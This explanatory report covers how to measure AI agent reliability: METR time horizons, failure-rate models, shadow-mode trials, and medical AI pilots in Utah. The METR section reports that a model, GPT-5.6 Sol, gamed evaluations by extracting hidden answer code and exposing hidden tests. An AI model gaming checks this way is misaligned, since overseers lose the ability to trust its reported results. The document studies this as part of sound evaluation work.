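A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent's run may last well under an hour. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do any two hours of an employee's work. The people METR times come to each task cold, as a new hire would, and someone who knew the project would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, and agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge it as a whole.

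The published figures rose steeply over 2025 and 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. For Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

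METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 from two months before, but that the interval is too wide to show whether progress had sped up.

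METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended mostly on how the testers scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

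| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The episode also matters for the checked steps above, because an agent that learns how a check works may pass it without doing the work.

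METR has since extended its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

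Models did much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A constant failure rate, and why it doesn't quite fit

The step-by-step argument has a smooth version. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a paper from the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

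success = 2^(−t/T)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. One number, T, would describe the agent completely, so its 50% horizon would be enough to calculate its success rate at any other length.

The 80% horizons offer a test. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is T × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 T.

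| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | about 4 hours |

The constant-failure-rate model overestimates the 80% horizon every time. The gap is largest for Opus 4.5, and it is hard to judge for Mythos Preview because the 50% horizon is only a lower bound. These horizons are all read from fitted curves and are noisy for any single AI model, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, found the same pattern across models. Their 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times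 shorter.

Agents fail on short tasks more often than their results on long tasks suggest. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes, meaning it succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person that long. If its failure rate were constant over the course of a task, it would fail about 6% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. On METR's curve it fails 20% of them, as one would expect of a savant-like system that sometimes misunderstands a task from the outset.

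In a re-analysis of METR's data, Gus Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate change with length. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in the study of survival times, which adds a second number, k:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so success is lower than Ord's model predicts on tasks shorter than T and higher on longer ones. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their k was not clearly higher or lower.

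Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that he was convinced because k is statistically significantly below 1 for every model. He puts k at about 0.6 for the typical agent. Oddly, the human figure implies that if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones. Opus 4.5 still puzzles him because the wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons looked to him like a sign of a k closer to the human one, but Hamilton's estimate for it is close to those for other agents.

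A mixture of tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if no individual run gets safer as it goes on. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others hopeless, it fails the hopeless ones even when they are short and completes many of the easy ones even when they are long. Hamilton and Ord infer the rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, and Hamilton notes that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data.

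Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its 50% horizon of about two hours is an average over tasks with very different success rates. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts per task would solve about 66% of the whole set at least once. If that were true of every task, five attempts would solve 97%.

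### Splitting a long task

Short runs look very attractive on Ord's original model. Take an agent with T = 2 hours and a task that would take a person eight hours. In one go the agent succeeds 6% of the time, so it needs 16 attempts on average, or 128 hours of work per success. (The hours here are human task time, and the agent's own running time would be shorter.)

If the task is divided into sixteen half-hour pieces and each piece is checked before the next one starts, the agent completes a piece 84% of the time. The sixteen pieces then take about 19 runs, or 9.5 hours, which is less than a thirteenth of the time the same agent would need if it attempted the whole task in each run.

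The table repeats the calculation with k = 0.6, the end of Hamilton's range that is furthest from Ord's original model.

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task in one go | 6% | 20% |
| Hours of work per success, in one go | 128 | 39 |
| Success on one half-hour piece | 84% | 74% |
| Hours of work in sixteen checked pieces | 9.5 | 10.8 |
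| Success in sixteen pieces with no checks | 6% | 0.8% |

Splitting still wins with k = 0.6, but the saving shrinks from about thirteenfold to less than fourfold.

The bottom row shows that the gain comes entirely from the checks. If the failure rate is constant, sixteen unchecked short runs in a row all succeed as often as one long run. If the rate falls as a run goes on, they do far worse, because the agent faces the high early failure rate sixteen times. Splitting a task into short runs and combining the results unread is therefore a bad way to use these systems.

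The arithmetic also assumes that the task can be split into shorter ones. METR deliberately chose tasks that can't be trivially split, and its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. By the same reasoning, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The shop's forty refund requests are forty short tasks, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Moving the order records to a new database is somewhere in between. The shop can check each table as it arrives, but if the agent misunderstands how orders relate to refunds, the database may be wrong even though each table looks fine by itself.

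Even when a task can be divided, somebody has to divide it. The pieces may also be harder than METR's half-hour tasks, which come with everything the agent needs to know. The ninth piece of a database migration, for example, depends on decisions made in the previous eight.

If the check catches 90% of bad pieces and the failure rate is constant, a job split into short pieces is right about 74% of the time once finished. With the same check, only 40% of the eight-hour runs that pass would be right. Splitting is still better, but the shop can't assume that a finished job is correct. The checks also take someone's time, and nineteen of them may cost more than the agent does.

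Independent failures are the least realistic assumption, given GPT-5's record. The opposite assumption is that an agent that fails a piece once would fail it every time, so retries would be useless. The agent would then complete an average of 13 or 14 of the sixteen pieces if the failure rate is constant, or about 12 if k is 0.6. A person would have to do the rest, which would take between one and two hours instead of eight. With one long run, in 80% to 94% of cases the same person would have to start again or search eight hours of work for the fault.

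### Are the high-reliability horizons catching up?

The 50% horizon is the wrong number for most deployments. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, makes this objection to the excitement over Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%.

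The optimistic reply is that horizons at higher success rates trail the 50% horizon by a fixed delay. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates. If the 80% horizon stays about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the delay is 16 months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, it is a little over eight months.

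Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, and the horizon of a working week in METR's November results is at about the top of her range.

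The 80% horizon has grown less steadily than that argument requires. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 27. With Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon then rose roughly ninefold to about 4 hours, while the 50% horizon grew at least threefold. Some of that jump may come from METR's switch to a larger task suite between the two measurements. On these figures, the 80% horizon lagged behind in 2025 and caught up in early 2026, but with so few data points, it could easily fall behind again.

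Naam objects that the tests themselves are misleading. He finds 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using figures the companies have published about their own research work. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A projection of METR's 80% horizon from general benchmark scores is 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such projections imply.

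Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while the companies' tasks are done by people who know the work. Naam says researchers had estimated this effect at up to tenfold, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap unexplained. He also compares against a projection, so his comparison is stronger evidence that the forecasts are too high than that METR's measurements are.

In the same data, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, and the October figure for the longer tasks would be about 21%. It was 35%, so here too success falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would imply, though the longer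 tasks may also be of a different kind.

When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, agents can still complete many long tasks, but keeping runs short does less to make them highly reliable. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, yet by Naam's adjusted figure they fail one in five tasks of about 15 minutes. Tasks would have to be very short before failures became rare. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at 1 minute 44 seconds, and k = 0.6 would put it at 6 seconds.

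METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the available results about equally well, so nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on Hamilton's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01%.

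## What can a shadow-mode trial show, and what can it not?

Nobody publishes an agent's failure rate on one shop's refund requests, so the shop has to measure it. Shadow mode lets the shop do this on real requests without risk to customers.

Carmakers made the term "shadow mode" well known. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that Tesla's self-driving system would run in shadow mode to gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents. Tesla later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International printed in 2018, that features ran in the background on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars without moving the controls. Tesla could then compare the software's choices with what drivers did.

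*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how hospitals test models on live patients in the same way, with the predictions hidden from clinicians. Web engineers do something similar when they send a copy of live traffic to a new software release and discard its responses.

### Running the trial

When a clerk receives a request, the shop copies it to the system, along with the order record as it stands at that moment. If the system reads the database after the clerk has paid the refund, the database already contains the answer. Old records often contain this kind of leak. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, warns that researchers may choose test patients using facts that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction, and a silent trial can expose the mistake.

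The shop also has to block every action the system could take in the outside world. That is easy with a program that only outputs a label, but an agent sends emails, pays refunds and edits records. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around such models, describes hooks, which are small programs that run whenever an agent calls a tool or writes a file. A hook could record a refund the agent tries to pay and block it. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper without field data, suggests that small companies start with "read-first" agents, which can search, compare and draft but can't write to any system.

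The log should include the agent's steps as well as its final answer. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on written operating procedures. In a domain modelled on banks' customer identity checks, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from runs where the agent used none of the prescribed verification tools. A comparison of final answers would count all of these as successes. Across the whole benchmark, this happened in only 2.1% to 4.5% of runs.

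Next, the shop compares the log with the clerks' decisions, and experts judge the disagreements, ideally without knowing which decision came from the system. Sometimes neither side may have made an error. *RecSys Factory* (2026), on agents that help run an industrial recommendation system, reports that some of the agents' diagnoses made sense but broke business rules the agents couldn't see. Operators also sometimes acted on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had written down. In the shop, a manager might have told the clerks to be generous after a bad batch of headphones. The system could match their decisions only by luck, and writing the rule down would fix this.

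The shop should set the pass mark before it sees any results, with a separate mark for each kind of mistake. Kwong and colleagues tested a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images of infants. Their clinicians set a target of catching 90% of the obstructed kidneys, because missing one would be particularly harmful. Overall accuracy would have been a poor target, because only 11% of the kidneys in the original data were obstructed and a model that always answered "not obstructed" would have been right 89% of the time.

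Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no formal guidelines for silent (shadow-mode) trials and found that some trials measured things of no clinical use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 empirical studies of how medical AI performs after development, and silent trials were one of the five kinds of evidence they included.

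### What an unreliable system is good for

A shadow trial can be worth running even if the system fails it. On a held-out fifth of its original data, the kidney model had a discrimination of 0.90. On new patients between August and December 2020 this fell to 0.50, which is chance level, because the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. No clinician acted on these predictions. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised discrimination to 0.85, and a retrained version of the model reached 0.91 on a later group of patients.

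A shadow-mode trial of a savant-like system is most useful for showing which kinds of request it handles well. The shop can sort its requests into groups, such as missing parcels, late returns and faulty goods, and count the system's errors in each. If the system handles missing parcels well, the shop can consider it for those and keep clerks on the rest. Public benchmarks can't show this, since a model that does well at retail tasks may do badly at car insurance. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for local evaluation in hospitals.

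The trial also produces a list of human decisions worth rechecking. Suppose clerks get 95% of yes-or-no refund decisions right. The table shows the expected results of a 1,000-request trial for three systems.

| | Perfect system | 90% accurate, errors independent of the clerks' | 90% accurate, repeats 40 of the clerks' 50 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 950 | 860 | 930 |
| Disagreements | 50 | 140 | 70 |
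| Disagreements where the clerk was wrong | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Disagreements where the system was wrong | 0 | 95 | 60 |
| Agreements where both were wrong | 0 | 5 | 40 |

In the middle column, the system is wrong twice as often as the clerks. Even so, a supervisor who reviews the 140 disagreements finds 45 of the clerks' 50 errors, whereas 140 requests picked at random would contain about seven. In the last column, she finds only ten. So a system that makes different errors from people can be more useful for checking their work than an equally accurate system that makes similar ones.

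The supervisor should see this list only after the clerks have made their decisions. If the shop tells a clerk about a disagreement while he can still change his mind, the system is assisting him and is no longer in shadow mode. He may then correct a mistake or give in to the system when he was right, and either raises the measured agreement. If the supervisor reverses some refunds the next morning, the comparison should still use the clerk's original decisions.

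Delaying a system's use while it runs in shadow mode does little harm when the system handles refunds, but may do more in a hospital. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that a silent model may produce a useful warning that no clinician sees, which complicates patients' consent. This is a reason to keep silent trials short. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that hospital teams testing models to predict when patients will deteriorate ran silent evaluations for two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months.

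### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the system handles 300 requests and the experts find no failures. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

After 300 cases without a failure, the shop can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure rule out rates above 3/n. The shop would need 3,000 such cases to rule out rates above 0.1%, and 30,000 to rule out rates above 0.01%. At forty requests each working morning, the three trials would take about eight working days, fifteen weeks and three years.

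Very rare failures require much longer trials. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving system would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it is no worse. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) likewise estimates that traditional testing could take hundreds of millions of miles, or decades. Shadow mode can collect the miles quickly from customers' cars, but the system doesn't control the car and can't crash it, so someone has to work out which of its choices would have caused a crash.

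The 1% limit also applies only to the overall mix of requests. If 2% of requests are late returns of faulty goods, 300 requests contain about six of them, and six successes rule out only failure rates above 39%. A savant-like system's failures may well fall in such a small group. The shop can pick extra cases of this kind from its archive or invent hard ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires similar tests before a model leaves shadow mode, including some on images severely distorted by metal implants.

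The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every failure. If they overlook half, 300 clean cases rule out only rates above 2%.

### Agreement with people is not accuracy

With 95%-accurate clerks, a perfect system agrees with them only 95% of the time, because it disagrees whenever they are wrong. A 90%-accurate system with independent errors agrees when both are right or both are wrong:

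0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If a manager required 98% agreement with these clerks before trusting the system, it could pass only by repeating at least three fifths of the clerks' mistakes.

If the clerks are right 95% of the time, a system that agrees with them on 95% of cases could be anywhere from 90% to 100% accurate. It is 100% accurate if the clerks are wrong in every disagreement, and 90% accurate if it repeats all their mistakes and is wrong in every disagreement.

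Having experts judge the disagreements helps a lot, but it misses cases where the clerk and the system give the same wrong answer. In the last column of the table, the experts would find 60 system errors in 1,000 requests and estimate the system's accuracy at 94%, but the true figure is 90%. They can correct this by also checking a random sample of agreements. A sample of 100 would contain about four shared errors, enough to show that they had overestimated the system.

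Where possible, a shadow-mode trial should compare the system's predictions with what eventually happened, as well as with people's judgments. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions, in which the researchers compared each predicted length of stay with the actual one. This comparison avoids marking the system wrong for disagreeing with a person's mistake, although staff decisions still affect how long a patient stays.

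Other outcomes depend almost entirely on human decisions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it, so a warning would have counted as correct even if the operation was unnecessary. The shop has a similar problem because it rarely learns whether a customer it turned down was telling the truth.

### Cases with many steps

Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, such as looking up the order, asking the customer a question and checking the stock. If the system agrees with the clerk 95% of the time at each step, they agree on all 20 steps in only 36% of cases. On average, they agree for the first 12 steps. Once they disagree, the record shows what followed from the clerk's choice, not the system's.

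In a shadow-mode trial, a clerk might ask a customer for a photo of her headphones when the system would have asked for the serial number. The customer sends the photo. From then on, the system is reading a conversation it wouldn't have had, and nobody knows how she would have answered the question about the serial number.

In shadow mode the software gets real sensor data but doesn't control the car, so its choices never affect what the sensors pick up next. Driving researchers call this the open-loop problem. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) concludes that a reliable safety assessment has to close the loop.

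The shop could reset the system after every step by giving it the clerk's version of the case and asking for the next action. This tests all 20 steps, but it also removes each of the system's mistakes before the next step. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small early error can cascade into actions with serious effects, and the resets hide such cascades.

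The 36% may be too low because some differences are harmless, such as reading the returns policy before the order, and because agreement is likely to be uneven. If the system always agrees with the clerk on half the cases and agrees on 90% of steps in the other half, average agreement per step is still 95%, but 56% of cases match to the end. Most of those come from the half where the system always agrees, though, so the trial covers the hard cases worst.

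### What stays out of sight

A shadow trial can't show how people will react to the system. For example, a clerk may save no time with a correct draft, or be misled by an incorrect one. According to *DEPLOYR*, the real test of a medical model is its effect on patients or operations, rather than how well its predictions separate sick patients from healthy ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* similarly assigns missing data, calibration and subgroup performance to the silent phase, and leaves automation bias, overridden advice and disrupted routines to later studies in which clinicians see the output.

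A shadow-mode trial also can't show how customers would react to the system's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. Some customers may argue with a refusal they would have accepted from a person. Others may learn which phrases get money out of the system.

The trial also doesn't test how well the agent recovers from its own mistakes or from rejected actions, although unrecovered tool failures were the main problem in Li and colleagues' business tasks. In shadow mode the hook stops the refund before it reaches the payment system, so the payment system never rejects it. Unless the shop simulates such rejections, the trial skips the situations in which agents fail most.

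The system may also change after the trial. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a product's behaviour can change without any visible change to its code when a supplier releases a new model version or a company edits its prompts or reference documents. If the supplier replaces the model a week after the trial, the 300 clean cases are evidence about a model that the shop no longer uses. The shop can ask for a fixed version, or at least keep the recorded cases and run them again after each update. Rerunning them takes little work because the experts have already judged them, but it can't reveal failures on new kinds of request.

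### Simulation, replay and small live releases

Simulation can fill in some of the consequences that a shadow-mode trial doesn't show. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, start a simulation from a recorded traffic scene and model how the surrounding drivers would react to the software's choices. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, runs a virtual car alongside the real one. As the two drift apart, the real sensor readings no longer match the virtual car's position, so Wang converts them to the virtual car's point of view and limits how long each virtual car runs. Such simulations also raise false alarms, which people have to remove by hand, according to *A Needle in a Haystack*.

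For refunds, the shop could have a second language model play the customer. The results would then depend on how well that model imitates real customers, including the angry and dishonest ones.

The shop can also learn more from its existing records by using off-policy evaluation. *AI as an intervention* recommends this method, alongside silent trials, as a step before expensive randomised trials. In the simplest version, the shop keeps only the cases in which the clerk did everything the system would have done. It then gives more weight to cases in which the clerk's choices were unusual, so that they stand in for similar cases in which he chose differently.

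In long cases this leaves little data. With 95% agreement per step, about 360 of 1,000 twenty-step cases are usable, and with 80% agreement only about 12 are. The weights are also wrong if clerks act on reasons missing from the record, as the operators did in *RecSys Factory*. If clerks refund late returns only when the customer sounds honest on the phone, those refunds will look safer than the ones the system would make.

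A small live release avoids both problems because the system's decisions take effect. The shop could pick a group of requests that the system handled without failure in 300 shadow cases, then randomly assign 200 new ones to the system and 200 to clerks. If the failure rate is below 1%, the shop should expect at most two wrong decisions from the system. It can limit the harm by checking each of the system's decisions the same day, and it can compare complaints, repeat messages and staff time between the two groups. *DEPLOYR* describes an easier design for systems that alert staff only above a risk threshold: comparing cases just above the threshold with those just below it.

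In the review of hospital deterioration models, every team that reported lower mortality had run a small live trial, lasting about ten months on average. This is weak evidence for live trials, since a model whose output nobody sees cannot lower mortality. But it does show that measuring benefits may take much longer than checking predictions. Live trials can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 200 live refunds without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

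## What happened when systems moved from shadow mode to acting alone?

Few language-model systems with a published record have acted alone. Hospitals have given more people access to them but have not let them act. Utah planned to let software renew prescriptions by itself, but seven months later doctors were still approving every renewal. Software teams have given these systems more autonomy, but they have relied more on developers' trust than on measured error rates.

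### Hospitals

Silent trials are an established step in medicine. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running them in pathology laboratories, cites a review that found 75 such trials in 16 countries.

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choice of antibiotics with doctors' choices for 493 past hospital admissions. Empiric antibiotics are those prescribed before a laboratory has identified the infection. The model's choices followed rules for responsible antibiotic use more closely than the doctors' choices did, and they cost slightly less over the first 24 hours.

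The researchers don't claim that the model was safer or better for patients, because they didn't measure patient outcomes. Scoring decisions by how well they follow the rules also favours a system that knows the rules well, while a doctor may have had a good reason to depart from them. The researchers next propose a shadow-mode trial on current patients, then a trial in which clinicians decide, but no trial in which the model acts alone.

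A system can score well against guidelines and still give harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review by doctors of 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where a language model advised staff in 2024. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%). Clinicians could reject that advice, but if the system had been acting alone, the harmful recommendations in all 115 cases would have taken effect.

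Duke's health system introduced Scout, a tool that searches patient records and summarises what it finds, in stages. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a randomised trial across seven specialties from September to December 2025. Staff finished tasks faster with Scout, and the results were no worse in accuracy, completeness or relevance. A security review followed, and in July 2026 Duke opened the tool to the whole system, nine and a half months after the first limited launch. Many more people could then use Scout, but it remained an assistant that found and summarised information for them.

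Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, also used shadow mode to create a comparison group. In 2025 it gave one group of clinicians a language-model adviser and ran the same adviser silently for the others, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The log recorded the warnings the second group would have received, so Penda could compare clinicians who saw the warnings with those who didn't. A shop could make a similar comparison after launch by keeping a random share of its refund requests in shadow mode.

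### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah let the telehealth company Doctronic test whether software could renew prescriptions without a doctor. A patient proves her identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

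The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to check every decision for the first 250 patients before a prescription goes out, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks for them.

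Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a different rule, under which doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same rule as the contract. The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so doctors would have to check 2,250 prescriptions under the per-class rule. Under the contract, they check 250 patients before renewals start going out unchecked, an average of 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renews one drug. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots, and a missed interaction with one of these can cause serious bleeding, but the 250 patients may include only a few who take them.

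In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The system sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers judged 31% of those escalations overcautious.

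At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and both doctors would question about 22. Doctors would handle the other 280 requests, about 87 of them needlessly. Acting alone, the system would save doctors a lot of work, but it would also approve somewhere between 22 and 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back to ask another question. Most of those renewals would probably be harmless, since the doctors asked for more information and didn't call the renewals dangerous.

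The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Even the 91% may be too high. Utah skipped shadow mode and started with assistance, so doctors saw the system's recommendation when they judged each case. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. The sample was also small. With 200 recommended renewals, for example, the margin of error on 91% would be about four points either way.

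Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study co-written by both of its founders, which the proposal in the contract cites. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, and the 91% from Utah suggests that the study's figure was a poor guide to it.

Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

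The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after it was made, called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch. The two sides later set up a joint working group, and the state dropped two drugs from the programme's list. In July the company expected to go fully automated soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A month later the programme was still in its first phase, so all the published results come from a system in which a doctor reviewed every renewal.

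### A stricter rule for the next pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved three more medical pilots. In one, Nolla Health's app scores acne from photos of the face and prescribes creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe its conditions, which are the clearest of any case here.

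| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every case before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Pass mark for moving up | None in the contract | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed "hard stops" |

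A hard stop is a patient who must not get the drug without seeing a doctor. Suppose Nolla's pass mark of 95% agreement with doctors applies to the first 100 patients, with one prescription each. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing, and one with a rate of exactly 95% would have a 62% chance. The agreement rule therefore screens out clearly weaker systems quite well.

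The rule on hard stops is much weaker than it sounds, because hard stops may be as rare as the shop's late returns of faulty goods. If only five of the 100 patients are hard stops, a system that misses one in five on average still has a 33% chance of catching all five. Nolla could lower that chance by adding invented hard-stop cases.

The agreement rule also needs to define agreement. Doctronic's system would miss a 95% threshold if only the first doctor's judgement counted, but would meet it if either doctor's approval were enough.

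Monthly sampling can show that a system is getting worse, but it is a poor way to catch individual errors. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets ten wrong. A 5% sample will miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample will miss all ten in about 35%.

### Computer operations and coding

Repairing online services looks like a good place to let agents act, because software can measure whether a repair worked. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 language-model systems for this work and classified them by what researchers had tested. Fourteen only advise a person, six investigate by themselves but can't change anything, and two can make changes within tight limits.

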